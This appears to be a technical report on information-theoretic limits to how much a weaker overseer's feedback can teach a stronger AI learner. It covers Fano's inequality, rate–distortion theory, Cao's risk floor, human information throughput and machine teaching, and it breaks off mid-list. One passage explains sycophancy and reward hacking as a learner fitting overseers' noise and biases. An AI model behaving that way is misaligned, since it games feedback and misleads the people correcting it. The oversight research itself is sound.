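# Information-theoretic bounds on how much a weaker overseer can convey to a stronger learner

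## The overseer as a source of information

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that know more, compute more or work faster than the people responsible for them. Developers steer such systems largely through feedback. People, or weaker models standing in for them, label outputs, choose between pairs of answers or write examples, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to fit. In this report, the *overseer* is whoever gives the feedback, and the *learner* is the stronger system trained on it. The overseer wants the learner to follow one of many possible rules. The learner sees only the feedback, not the rule, so the feedback limits what it can learn about what the overseer wants.

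The mathematics for that limit comes from Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), which sets aside the meaning of messages and treats each one as a selection from a set of possible messages. If the set has M equally likely members, each selection conveys log₂ M bits. In the game Twenty Questions, for example, 20 yes-or-no answers can identify one object among 2^20, or 1,048,576, if each question splits the remaining objects in half.

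Suppose an assistant's behaviour depends on 20 separate yes-or-no policies, such as whether to ask before deleting a file or whether to volunteer its doubts. Each combination of settings is a candidate rule, so there are 2^20 candidates. The overseer wants exactly one of them, and 20 bits are enough to identify it.

### Measuring what gets through

The *hypothesis class* is the set of rules the learner considers possible, here 1,048,576. The *prior* is what the learner assumes or knows before any feedback, including which rules it finds easiest to learn. One can write it as a probability p for each rule. *Entropy* measures the uncertainty in these probabilities. It is the average of log₂(1/p), given by H = Σ p log₂(1/p). If all the rules are equally likely, the entropy is 20 bits.

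Uneven probabilities lower the entropy. Shannon's example is a source of four letters with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which has an entropy of 7/4 bits per letter, compared with 2 bits if the letters were equally likely. Similarly, a learner that gives one rule a probability of one half, and spreads the other half evenly over the rest, starts with about 11 bits of uncertainty instead of 20. The overseer can confirm the favoured rule with one bit if it is right, but has to supply about 21 bits if it is wrong, one more than if all the rules had been equally likely.

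*Mutual information* is the average number of bits by which seeing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If W is the rule the overseer wants and F is the feedback, then I(W;F) = H(W) − H(W|F), the uncertainty about W beforehand minus the average uncertainty left once F is known. This is the *value-relevant information* in the feedback. It also equals H(F) − H(F|W), so it cannot exceed the entropy of the feedback, which for a yes-or-no label is at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A label conveys a full bit only if it is accurate and the learner thought both answers equally likely. If only one of 1,024 equally likely candidate rules would produce a "yes", an accurate answer carries 0.011 bits on average, because the learner could nearly always have guessed it.

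Errors can remove more information than the number of wrong symbols suggests. Shannon considered a line carrying 1,000 binary symbols a second, of which noise flips one in a hundred. The line transmits 919 bits a second, rather than 990, because the receiver does not know which ten symbols are wrong. If noise flips half the symbols, the line transmits no information, even though about 500 symbols a second still arrive correct by chance.

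The *channel capacity* is the largest mutual information that one use of a noisy signal can carry. For a yes-or-no label that is wrong with probability η (the *noise rate*), regardless of which answer is true, the capacity is 1 − H(η), where H(η) = η log₂(1/η) + (1 − η) log₂(1/(1 − η)). A label that is wrong 30% of the time has H(0.3) ≈ 0.88, so it carries at most about 0.12 bits, roughly an eighth of what a perfect label can carry. The overseer therefore needs at least 169 such labels to convey all 20 bits. Fano's inequality, which bounds the chance of a wrong guess when information is insufficient, makes this lower bound precise. The number of noisy labels that suffices is larger.

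*Kullback–Leibler divergence*, D(P‖Q) = Σ P log₂(P/Q), compares two sets of probabilities. It is the average number of bits wasted by a code designed for Q when P is true. Giving each of Shannon's four letters a two-bit code, as if they were equally likely, wastes a quarter of a bit per letter. The same measure applies to changes of belief. A learner that starts at 50–50 between yes and no, and then receives a "yes" from an overseer who errs 30% of the time, moves to 70–30. The divergence of the new belief from the old is 0.12 bits. This matches the capacity figure because mutual information is the average divergence of the learner's belief after the signal from its belief before.

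Under the *data-processing inequality*, processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, applied this result to the overseer as well as to the learner. In Cao's model, the overseer's values are turned into an internal judgment and then into observable feedback. The first stage has a cognitive capacity and the second an articulation capacity, and the smaller of the two limits how much information can pass through both stages. Suppose an overseer's judgment matches the intended rule 90% of the time, and the overseer independently misreports that judgment 10% of the time. The resulting label is wrong 18% of the time. The judgment carries 0.53 bits of information and the label carries 0.32, and no training method applied to the labels can recover the difference. Cao notes that the smaller capacity is only an upper bound, which a real pair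 of stages may not reach. In this example, both stages have a capacity of 0.53 bits, so the label falls 0.21 bits short of the bound.

### How an overseer can be weaker

An overseer may have less knowledge, computation or time than the learner. The literature often treats these limits as one condition, though they reduce different quantities.

Missing knowledge reduces what each of the overseer's judgments can distinguish. It also tends to produce *systematic error*, a mistake the overseer repeats on the same kind of case. A reviewer who does not know that two drugs interact will approve the same bad prescription every time, so asking again adds no information. Many experiments create this weakness by letting the stronger models read a text that the judge cannot see. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports clear gains from debate in one such setting,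 but warns that future models may surpass their supervisors in ways other than what they have read. Consistent with this warning, Kenton (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that debate outperformed a judge answering alone when the judge lacked the text, but gave mixed results on tasks with nothing hidden, including mathematics, coding and logic.

Missing computation is harder to see in Shannon's framework, because mutual information ignores how much computation a reader needs to extract the information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted, encrypted messages. They have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since an unlimited computer could decrypt them, but they are useless to a reader who cannot. The paper therefore defines usable information relative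 to the predictors an observer can run. Processing can increase usable information, as decryption does. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the decrypted text contains no information about the plans that the encrypted text lacked. An overseer reading a long program can be in the same position as the reader who cannot decrypt, giving a verdict that conveys little even though the program contains every fact needed for a sound one. A stronger learner can extract more from the overseer's labels than a weaker reader could, up to the mutual information.

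An overseer with limited time could judge any single action well, but not every action. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that this is the more central problem, because people would eventually understand a given action by an AI system, but the system takes too many actions for anyone to spend that long on each. The oversight budget per action then determines both the number of labels and their accuracy. Suppose that in an hour an overseer can produce either 100 hurried labels, wrong 30% of the time, or 20 careful ones, wrong 5% of the time. The hurried batch carries at most 11.9 bits and the careful one at most 14.3, though other numbers could favor the hurried batch. The essay suggests that if larger models learn from fewer examples, developers may do best with far fewer and far more expensive labels than they use today.

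### The kinds of feedback

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that many kinds of feedback fit one model. The overseer chooses an option from a set, and the probability of each option is proportional to exp(β × reward), where reward is a number for how good the overseer considers the option. The coefficient β measures the overseer's reliability. When β is zero the choice is random, and as β grows the overseer nearly always chooses the best option. The learner starts with a prior over reward functions and updates it by Bayes' rule after each choice. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses this model, to select which situations and feedback to give a learner.

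In the simplest form of feedback, the overseer labels one case acceptable or unacceptable, which conveys at most 1 bit. A label chosen from k categories can convey up to log₂ k bits if the overseer can tell the categories apart.

In a pairwise comparison, the overseer sees two outputs and picks the better one. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) attributes the popularity of this format to the assumption that people find relative judgments easier than absolute scores. Each comparison again conveys at most 1 bit, or 1.58 bits if the overseer may declare a tie. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, a perfectly reliable comparison rules out all the weights on one side of a plane through the space of possible weights. Comparisons between outputs with similar rewards convey much less. If β times the difference in reward is 0.1, the overseer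 picks the better option 52.5% of the time, and the choice carries about 0.002 bits about which option that was. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) makes the more general point that a comparison label can have high entropy but carry arbitrarily little information about the reward the person would settle on after deliberation.

A demonstration is an example of the wanted behaviour from start to finish. The overseer implicitly chooses it from everything they could have done instead, which can be a huge set. Ten moves with four directions each make 2^20 possible paths. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this kind of feedback with a small grid world in which a robot has to reach a goal near a rug. One comparison between two paths that both end at the goal shows only that the robot should avoid the rug, while one demonstration also shows that the goal is good. In their experiments, demonstrations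 were the best feedback to request early on, and comparisons became better later, for fine-tuning. But the learner has to guess what the alternatives to a demonstration were, and a wrong guess distorts what it infers. The demonstration also doesn't indicate which parts mattered to the overseer and which were habit or accident.

Numerical rewards attach a score to something the learner did. Metz and colleagues use ratings from 1 to 10, which carry at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits each. In reinforcement learning, the learner generates its own attempts and receives only the scores. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) infers from this that k attempts at a problem, each scored pass or fail, supply at most k bits of useful information however long the attempts are, because without the scores the attempts contain no useful signal for improving at the task. Eight attempts therefore supply at most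 8 bits, and under 4 if the learner already passes 90% of the time. Scores from people also need some interpretation, because people tend to reward and punish relative to what they expected. Jeon and colleagues build this finding into their model.

Finally, the overseer may give a verdict on arguments. In debate, two strong systems defend opposite answers and the overseer decides between them; in consultancy, a single system argues for one answer and the overseer questions it. The verdict still conveys at most 1 bit, but it may concern a question the overseer could not have answered unaided. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, about half of them starting with a false general belief. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but consultancy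 did not help. If the errors were independent and fell evenly on both answers, a verdict of 57.6% accuracy would carry about 0.017 bits. The 41.3% judgments would carry slightly more, about 0.022 bits, to a receiver who knew to reverse them, because mutual information measures what a receiver who fully knew the error pattern could extract. A learner trained simply to agree with its overseer does not know that pattern, so for that learner debate is an improvement.

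### Informing and selecting

Shannon mentions the standardized greeting telegrams of the time, which encoded a sentence or two as a short sequence of numbers. The numbers were enough because the receiving office already had the sentences. In his extreme example, the digits of π need no channel because a second machine can compute them at the receiving end.

Feedback can *inform* the learner, by supplying content the learner could not have produced, or *select* among things the learner can already represent. Selecting can take far fewer bits. If the learner already has a rule among its 2^20 candidates, 20 bits are enough to select it, even if describing the rule to a learner that lacked it would take millions.

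Much of training on feedback seems to select among abilities that a large language model already has. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) estimates how short a program can be and still adapt a pretrained model to a task. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the unadapted models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised OLMo3-32B's score to 72.2%. A program that small seems more likely to have brought out arithmetic the model had learned in pretraining, which used terabytes of data, than to have taught it arithmetic.

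The set of rules a learner can represent is not fixed, either. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) discuss AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play using only the rules of its games and practice against itself. By Shannon's measure it learned almost nothing, which Finzi and colleagues take as a sign that the measure misses what a computationally limited observer gains by computing. A strong learner can therefore add candidate rules without the overseer's help. But the rules of a game define winning, and no such rules define what a particular overseer wants. The learner can get that only from evidence about people, whether from the feedback or from human writing that shaped its prior. If the rule the overseer wants is missing from the learner's hypothesis class, even 20 error-free bits of feedback may lead it to a different rule that agrees with every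 label it has received.

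## Limits set by the capacity of the feedback channel

The overseer's feedback may carry too few bits to identify the intended rule, even when that rule is among the learner's candidates. The learner then has to guess among the rules that remain. Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on how often it will guess wrong.

### Fano's inequality

Let W be the wanted rule, one of M candidates, let Ŵ be the learner's guess, and let P be the probability that the guess is wrong. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain the result by asking how much uncertainty about W remains for someone who knows the guess. That person can first ask whether the guess is right, which settles at most H(P) bits. If it is wrong, M − 1 rules remain, and picking out the right one takes at most log₂(M − 1) more bits. This second step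 is needed only a fraction P of the time, so

H(W|Ŵ) ≤ H(P) + P log₂(M − 1).

If all M rules were equally likely at the start, the left-hand side equals log₂ M − I(W;Ŵ). By the data-processing inequality, the guess contains no more information about W than the feedback F does. Rounding H(P) up to 1 and M − 1 up to M then gives the usual form:

P ≥ 1 − (I(W;F) + 1) / log₂ M.

For the assistant with 20 yes-or-no policies, log₂ M is 20. If the feedback carries only 10 bits, the learner picks the wrong rule with probability P of at least 1 − 11/20, or 45%. This bound holds for any training method and any amount of computation. It assumes the learner starts with no idea which rule is right, and a learner with a better prior can do better.

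The true error rate can be much higher than 45%. If the 10 bits arrive as ten yes-or-no answers, there are only 1,024 possible sets of answers, so the learner can reach at most 1,024 of the 1,048,576 rules and is wrong at least 99.9% of the time. Fano's bound is lower because it covers every way of receiving 10 bits on average. Feedback that reveals the whole rule half the time, and nothing otherwise, also carries 10 bits on average, and a learner receiving it is wrong only about half the time. Scarlett and Cevher list this looseness among the method's limitations. If a learner may fail with probability δ, Fano's inequality typically gives a lower bound of 1 − δ times some critical number of samples. Stronger methods can raise that bound to nearly the full critical number, whatever δ is.

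Requiring the learner to identify the rule exactly is also a demanding standard, since an assistant with 19 of its 20 policies right may be good enough. Scarlett and Cevher give a version of the bound that allows for this by replacing log₂ M with log₂(M/N), where N is the number of rules close enough to a guess to count as correct. If two wrong policies are tolerable, N is 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 and log₂(M/N) is about 12.3. With 10 bits of feedback, the learner gets more than two policies wrong at least 10% of the time. If three wrong policies are tolerable, the bound falls below zero, so it no longer limits how well the learner can do.

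### Trading bits against errors

Rate–distortion theory, also due to Shannon, deals with errors of different sizes more directly. Distortion measures how bad it is to reconstruct one thing when the source produced another. The rate–distortion function R(D) is the smallest mutual information between the source and its reconstruction that keeps the average distortion at or below D. For a single policy with two equally likely settings, where D is the chance of getting the setting wrong, R(D) = 1 − H(D).

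With 10 bits for 20 policies, the overseer has half a bit for each. Solving 1 − H(D) = 0.5 gives D ≈ 0.11, so at least 2.2 of the 20 policies will be wrong on average. If the overseer states ten policies and the learner guesses the other ten at random, five will be wrong on average. Codes that spread the bits over all the policies can do better, but they approach the limit only when they encode a large number of policies together.

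*The Cost of Compression* (2026) applies the theory to facts stored in a language model. If each fact has K equally likely answers, then R(D) = log₂ K − H(D) − D log₂(K − 1), which is Fano's inequality rearranged. A model with fewer than log₂ K bits of storage per fact must get some facts wrong, including facts it saw in training. The paper notes that codes can reach this limit when there are many independent facts, and the same is true of rules. An overseer with 10 bits for each of many 20-bit rules could convey half of them in full and leave the learner to guess the rest, for an error rate of about 50%. An overseer can therefore nearly attain Fano's 45% across a large collection of rules, but cannot come close to it with one rule and ten answers.

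### Cao's floor and ceiling

Cao uses Fano's inequality to put a lower bound on how badly a learner serves the overseer in the two-stage model from the previous section. Cao takes the smaller of the cognitive and articulation capacities in each context and averages these minimums over contexts to get a total capacity, C. Cao computes the capacities for the actual distribution of values, whereas Shannon's capacity assumes the most favourable distribution of inputs.

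To get from bits to consequences, Cao needs a link between misidentifying the target and acting badly. The link is a *separable codebook*, a list of M possible targets, each paired with an action that suits it. Losses run from 0 to 1. Each action has a loss of at most ε under its own target, and at least ε + Δ under any other. Cao also assumes that every action the learner might take can be matched to one of the targets, and that it has a loss of at least ε + Δ under all the rest. A learner with low loss must then have identified the target, so Fano's inequality applies. If every target is equally likely and the context gives no hint of which one is right, the expected loss, or *risk*, satisfies

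risk ≥ (ε + Δ) × (1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M), with C in bits.

Suppose any departure from the 20 wanted policies counts as a total loss, so ε = 0 and Δ = 1. After one label that is wrong 30% of the time, C is about 0.12 bits and the risk is at least 94%. Reducing the risk to 10% would require C to be at least 17 bits, or at least 35 bits with 40 policies. Cao infers that systems meant to serve many different values need proportionally more informative feedback.

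The size of the floor depends on Δ as well as on M. Cao gives ranking as an example, with the loss equal to the fraction of pairs in the wrong order. Ten items can be ranked in about 3.6 million ways, so specifying a ranking takes 21.8 bits, slightly more than the 20 policies require. But two rankings may differ in only one of the 45 pairs, so Δ is 1/45 and this codebook cannot give a floor above 2.2%. A smaller codebook of very different rankings might give a higher floor. Cao therefore defines the "information wall" as the highest floor that any admissible codebook gives.

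Cao pairs the floor with a ceiling from PAC-Bayes theory. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) This theory bounds how much worse a trained system can do on new cases than it did in training. Before seeing the data, one fixes a prior Q, which gives a probability to each predictor the system might become. Training replaces Q with a posterior P, and the system draws its predictor from P. The further P has moved from Q, the greater the danger that training has fitted accidents of the sample. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of m training examples, and ignoring a small term in log m,

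error on new cases ≤ training error + √((D(P‖Q) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

Both errors are averages over P. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is in nats, the natural-logarithm unit (1 bit is 0.69 nats). With 10,000 examples, a divergence of 100 nats and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.07. A system with 5% error in training would have an error of at most about 12% on new cases.

Cao bounds the divergence by the capacity of the overseer. On average, the divergence equals the information the trained system holds about its training data, plus a term for how poorly Q was chosen. This information has a useful part, about the true targets, and a residual part, about the noise and bias in the labels. The useful part is at most mC, plus whatever the contexts themselves reveal about the targets.

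Replacing the divergence with mC makes the ceiling weak, because m cancels and the square root is at least √(C/2) however many labels there are. For a perfect yes-or-no label, √(C/2) is 0.59, so the ceiling allows an error rate 59 percentage points above the training error. When C is above 2 nats (2.9 bits), the ceiling rules out no error rate at all. More informative feedback also raises the ceiling and lowers the floor, which widens the interval between them. The original PAC-Bayes bound still tightens as labels are added if the divergence grows more slowly than m, as it can when many labels concern one rule.

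For the floor and ceiling to apply to the same risk, training must also use the expected true loss given each piece of feedback. To compute that loss, a developer would need to know how probable each target is given the feedback, which is usually what the developer is trying to find out.

The split between useful and residual information suggests an explanation for sycophancy (telling overseers what they want to hear) and reward hacking (scoring well in unintended ways). Once the learner has extracted everything the labels contain about the true targets, it can fit the labels more closely only by learning the overseer's noise and biases. This explanation seems plausible to the extent that overseers' errors follow a pattern, but Cao reports no experiments that test it.

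### Whether more labels can cross the floor

Cao's floor does not depend on the number of labels, and Cao concludes that adding labels alone cannot get past it. But the theorem concerns a single target, about which the learner receives one feedback signal before it acts. In Cao's model, a larger dataset adds newly drawn targets, each labelled once. The m labels together can carry mC bits, but only C bits concern any one target.

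An overseer who wants the same thing throughout is in a different position. If the target is fixed and the labels err independently of one another, Scarlett and Cevher show that the information in m labels is at most the sum of the information in each, or mC. The same limit holds if the learner chooses each question in light of earlier answers. The floor becomes

risk ≥ (ε + Δ) × (1 − (mC + 1) / log₂ M),

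which falls as labels accumulate. For the 20 policies and labels that are wrong 30% of the time, it is 94% after one label, 36% after 100 and zero after 161. A floor of zero does not mean that the learner succeeds, but with enough labels it can. If the overseer answers 51 times about each policy and the learner takes the majority, the 1,020 labels leave less than a 3% chance of any mistake.

Repetition helps much less if the overseer forms a judgment once and then reports it many times. For the overseer in the previous section who sometimes misreports an imperfect judgment, more reports would raise the information from 0.32 bits towards the 0.53 bits in the judgment, but never above that. Cao's conclusion is right in this case, because the limit comes from the cognitive stage and more labels only correct errors from the articulation stage. For example, more labels from the reviewer who does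 not know that two drugs interact would not convey the interaction.

Which of these cases applies depends on what the feedback is about. A user with an unusual, one-off request gives an assistant one signal about one target. Labels from a million other people can improve the assistant's guess about what such users tend to want, but they add no information about how this user differs from that pattern. This is Cao's case, and a longer instruction or a clarifying question would help more than a larger dataset. When a company teaches its assistant a stable policy on deleting files, the target is fixed, so information from the labels accumulates to the extent that the labellers' mistakes are independent.

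### Human feedback and outside checks

*Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck* (Rodriguez Dominguez, 2026) claims that if a learner gets all its information about a target through people, and the human signal loses some of that information, then the learner's excess risk (how much worse it does than the best possible predictor) stays above some positive minimum, however much data or computation it uses.

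One of the paper's arguments uses rate–distortion theory to put a floor under the learner's error. The human signal S depends on the correct answer Y, and the trained learner depends on S, so the learner has at most I(Y;S) bits of information about Y. Keeping the average distortion down to D takes at least R(D) bits, so the distortion cannot fall below the level at which R(D) equals I(Y;S). For a balanced yes-or-no question and a label that is wrong 18% of the time, I(Y;S) is 0.32 bits and the floor is an 18% error rate. This floor holds for a learner that has only this one label. If a single rule determines the answers to many questions, the learner can pool the labels, and the calculation has to count the information in all of them, as with Cao's floor.

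The paper's general theorem assumes that any predictor that best fits the human feedback has an excess risk of at least some γ > 0. The proof adds only that training converges on these predictors, so a learner trained to fit the feedback as well as possible also ends up with an excess risk of at least γ. The floor therefore follows from an assumed gap between fitting the feedback and hitting the target, and the theorem does not derive that gap from lost information.

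Feedback can be lossy without producing such a separation. Suppose each label is wrong 30% of the time, independently of the case. Each label then loses 88% of its information, but the right rule disagrees with 30% of the labels, and any rule that gives different answers disagrees with more of them. Given enough data, fitting the labels leads to the right rule, and γ is zero.

Rodriguez Dominguez restates the result in six mathematical frameworks, but several versions have similar gaps. The PAC-Bayes version again assumes γ > 0. According to the version for training on preferences, any bias that varies between policies lowers the true quality of the policy people end up favouring, but a bias that only exaggerates the best policy's lead leaves it in first place. The causal version is stronger, because no number of labels can distinguish two different correct answers if both would lead people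 to give the same labels with the same probabilities. *STRIDE* (2026) describes a similar loss of information when a pass-or-fail score is the only feedback on a chain of reasoning, since solutions with different mistakes can all receive the same zero.

The paper's account of outside checks does not depend on the general theorem. If A is an auxiliary signal, such as the result of running a program or looking up a source, then

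I(Y;S,A) = I(Y;S) + I(Y;A|S).

The second term is the information the check adds once the human feedback is known. If A resolves all the uncertainty that remains after the feedback, the floor disappears. A program's test results may resolve whether the code works, but they provide much less information about whether it is the program the user wanted, unless somebody has written that into the tests.

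Rodriguez Dominguez tested this on GSM8K, using pairs of solutions to the same problem, one correct and one incorrect. A score based on human feedback alone picked the correct solution 69.6% of the time. Adding an auxiliary signal, whether the final answer matched the answer key, raised this to 86.8% when the signal had a quarter of the weight, 98.3% at half and 100% at three quarters. The experiment defined a correct solution by the same match, so the auxiliary signal was bound to reach 100% on its own. The result confirms that an answer key is informative, but it is little evidence about the weaker checks available when there is no key.

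On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, a reward model that judged style picked the working program 48.1% of the time, which is about chance. Selecting by test results alone picked it every time. An equal mixture of the two scores also picked it only 48.1% of the time, which Rodriguez Dominguez attributes to the way the experiment normalised the scores before mixing them. The mixture included all the information needed to pick the working program, but this way of combining the scores did not use it. Adding a signal raises the limit on what a learner can achieve, but the training method still has to use that signal.

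The experiments on real preferences give the theory little support. Rodriguez Dominguez trained three small reward models on people's choices between chatbot answers, then tried mixing in a score from TinyLlama, a small language model, based on how probable it considered each answer. With 1,000 training pairs, the reward models predicted 39.9% to 44.1% of held-out choices, and the best mixtures 44.0% to 46.5%. Random guessing would get 50%, so something other than the capacity of human feedback was probably at fault. The test answers were also human choices, so the experiment could not reveal a gap between human feedback and some separate truth. Larger training sets gave these accuracies:

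| Reward model | 2,000 pairs: human only / mixed | 8,000 pairs: human only / mixed | 16,000 pairs: human only / mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 37.3% / 41.1% | 42.9% / 42.7% | 43.7% / 46.1% |
| DistilRoBERTa | 35.5% / 39.5% | 44.6% / 43.0% | 44.1% / 44.7% |
| RoBERTa-base | 34.9% / 38.4% | 44.4% / 42.8% | 45.7% / 46.5% |

These results do not clearly show a fixed floor, which would appear as accuracy levelling off with more data. Human feedback alone did better than the mixture for all three models at 8,000 pairs, and two of the three were still improving at 16,000. The paper nevertheless describes the results as a persistent gap that more data does not close.

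### How much a person can supply

None of these bounds gives a figure for an actual overseer's capacity. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, reviewed nearly a century of measurements and put the information throughput of human behaviour at about 10 bits per second. They count the different actions a person could have taken in a given time, ignoring variations that don't affect the task. An advanced typist makes about 10 keystrokes a second, and English text is so predictable that its entropy is about 1 bit per character, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out, pressing the same key slightly harder does not count, because the text is the same.

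Other activities give similar rates. A record holder memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds. That order takes about 226 bits to specify, so the rate was about 18 bits per second. The rate is about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits for five minutes, and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. The senses, by comparison, take in about a billion bits per second.

Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, as *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports. This matters little here, since judging an AI system's output is deliberate. A narrower measurement gives a lower figure of 3 to 4 bits per second for cognitive control. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) varied how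 uncertain their stimuli were and how long people saw them, and estimated this figure from the accuracy of the responses.

At 10 bits per second, a person working 2,000 hours a year would produce 72 million bits. An overseer who makes one comparison every 30 seconds makes 240,000 comparisons in that time, which carry at most 240,000 bits, or a third of one percent of the 72 million. If 30% of the choices are wrong, the comparisons carry at most about 28,500 bits. Most of the shortfall comes from the format, which reduces 30 seconds of work to a single choice between two options. Spending ten seconds typing a reason could add as many as 100 bits, though many of those would describe the wording rather than what the overseer wants.

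Throughput also limits how well the overseer can judge. Zheng and Meister list reading at 28 to 45 bits per second. At 1 bit per character and five characters per word, this rate allows very roughly 170 to 270 words in 30 seconds. An overseer comparing two 400-word answers in that time has to skim them and will probably make more mistakes.

Even so, 28,500 bits is more than 1,400 times the number needed to select one setting of the 20 policies. A year of comparisons could therefore identify a far more complex rule, as long as the target stays fixed, the errors are independent and the comparisons do not keep repeating the same information. If each of the 240,000 comparisons instead concerned a different user with a separate one-off wish, it would provide at most about 0.12 bits about that wish.

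## Teaching with well-chosen examples

A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit if the case is drawn at random or chosen by the learner. If the overseer chooses the case, the learner can also draw conclusions from that choice, so a single example can carry far more than one bit. *Machine teaching* studies how few examples a teacher who knows the right rule needs to teach it.

### Teaching sets

A *teaching set* for a rule is a set of labelled examples that fits that rule and no other in the hypothesis class. In *On the Complexity of Teaching*, Goldman and Kearns (1992) measured how hard a class is to teach by its *teaching dimension*, the smallest number of examples that can single out the hardest rule in the class.

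*The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015) illustrates this with rules that label each integer from 1 to 10 as negative if it is below some threshold and positive otherwise. To teach the threshold 9, the teacher shows that 8 is negative and 9 is positive. Two examples are enough for any threshold, even if the integers run to a million.

A learner that has to find the threshold by itself needs more examples. If it always asks about the middle of the remaining range (binary search), it can find one of 2^20 thresholds in 20 questions. *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) puts the error after n labels at roughly 1/n for random cases and 1/2^n for questions the learner chooses. Reaching an error of 0.1% therefore takes about 1,000 random labels or 10 chosen questions, while a teacher's two examples leave no error.

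For some classes, even the smallest teaching set must cover every case. If the overseer may want any combination of the assistant's 20 policies, an example about one policy gives no information about the others, so a teaching set needs an example for each of the 20.

Many rules that people state in words fall in between. For example, an overseer might allow the assistant to delete a file only if the user owns it, has a backup and has confirmed. According to *Mixed Initiative Active Learning*, such conjunctions have a teaching dimension of min(r + 2, n + 1), where r of the n features matter. Two acceptable cases that have only the relevant features in common show that the other features are irrelevant, and r unacceptable cases, each with a different relevant feature changed, show that every condition is necessary. With three relevant features out of 20, this takes five examples. Five yes-or-no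 answers alone can distinguish only 32 of the 3^20 (about 3.5 billion) possible conjunctions, so the choice of cases must convey the remaining information.

### What the choice of a case conveys

Suppose there are 2^20 possible situations and the overseer forbids exactly one of them. There are again 2^20 candidate rules, so the learner needs 20 bits. The overseer can convey them with one example by showing the forbidden situation. If the learner knows that the overseer will do this, the label adds no information, and all 20 bits come from the choice among 2^20 situations. A label on a randomly drawn situation would carry about 0.00002 bits, and a learner that had to ask about situations one by one might need 1,048,575 questions.

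Adding one more candidate, the rule that forbids nothing, raises the teaching dimension from 1 to 1,048,576. To teach that rule, the overseer has to show every situation, because any situation left out might be the forbidden one. The number of bits the learner needs barely changes, so the jump comes from what the examples can distinguish.

The jump occurs only if the learner ignores why the overseer picked those examples. A learner that assumes the overseer is cooperative can reason that the overseer would have shown a forbidden situation if there were one, so it needs no examples to conclude that everything is allowed. But this learner treats the overseer's silence as permission, so it cannot distinguish an overseer who has never thought of the dangerous situation from one who has considered every situation and approved it.

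### Ruling out codes

If the choice of a case can carry 20 bits, a teacher and a learner could use it to send any 20-bit message. They could number the rules and the cases in advance and let case 7, correctly labelled, stand for rule 7. One example would then teach any rule in any class with no more rules than cases. Simon (2022), in *Tournaments, Johnson Graphs, and NC-Teaching*, mentions the more extreme possibility of encoding a formula or a neural network in the sequence of examples. Theorists call such schemes *collusion* and exclude them because they bypass the question of what examples can convey. Codes are acceptable outside the theory. A written instruction is one, and it works if the learner reads it as the overseer meant it.

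*Teaching a Smarter Learner* (Goldman and Mathias, 1993) gives the usual test for collusion. A learner that settles on a rule after seeing the teacher's examples must keep that rule when it sees further examples that fit it. The numbered code can fail this test. Suppose rules 7 and 12 give the same labels to cases 7 and 12. Case 7 alone leads the learner to rule 7, and case 12 alone leads it to rule 12. If it sees both cases, it has to abandon one rule, even though both cases fit both rules.

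Several models of teaching pass the test and still let the learner use the teacher's choices. In *recursive teaching*, the teacher and learner first set aside the rules that take the fewest examples to single out. They then repeat this with the remaining rules until none are left. The recursive teaching dimension is the largest number of examples that any stage requires. When the overseer forbids at most one situation, the first stage removes every rule that forbids something, using one example for each. The only rule left forbids nothing and needs no examples. *A Labelled Sample Compression Scheme of Size at Most Quadratic* (Mansouri and Zilles, 2022) describes a class of 13 rules over five cases. Its hardest rule takes five examples under the ordinary definition, but no stage of recursive teaching takes more than three.

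In *preference-based teaching*, the learner's prior is an explicit ranking of the rules, and the learner adopts the highest-ranked rule that fits the examples. For instance, a learner that prefers to forbid nothing needs an example only when the overseer forbids something. For finite classes, the best ranking requires the same number of examples as recursive teaching.

*Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* (Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles, 2019) introduced *no-clash teaching*, which drops the ranking. Two rules clash if each fits the examples the teacher would use for the other. The teacher may assign any examples to any rule, as long as no two rules clash. The no-clash teaching dimension is the size of the largest teaching set under the best such assignment.

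No model that passes Goldman and Mathias's test can use fewer examples than clash-free teaching. If two rules clash, both fit all the examples in their two teaching sets, so a learner that saw all those examples would have to choose both rules at once. Conversely, if an assignment of teaching sets has no clashes, the learner can choose the rule that fits every example it has seen and whose whole teaching set is among them. Two such rules would clash, so there is never more than one.

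The test still allows arrangements that look much like codes. Take two of the assistant's policies, A and B, and let one example stand for each combination of settings:

- "A is on" means that both are on.
- "A is off" means that both are off.
- "B is on" means that B is on and A is off.
- "B is off" means that B is off and A is on.

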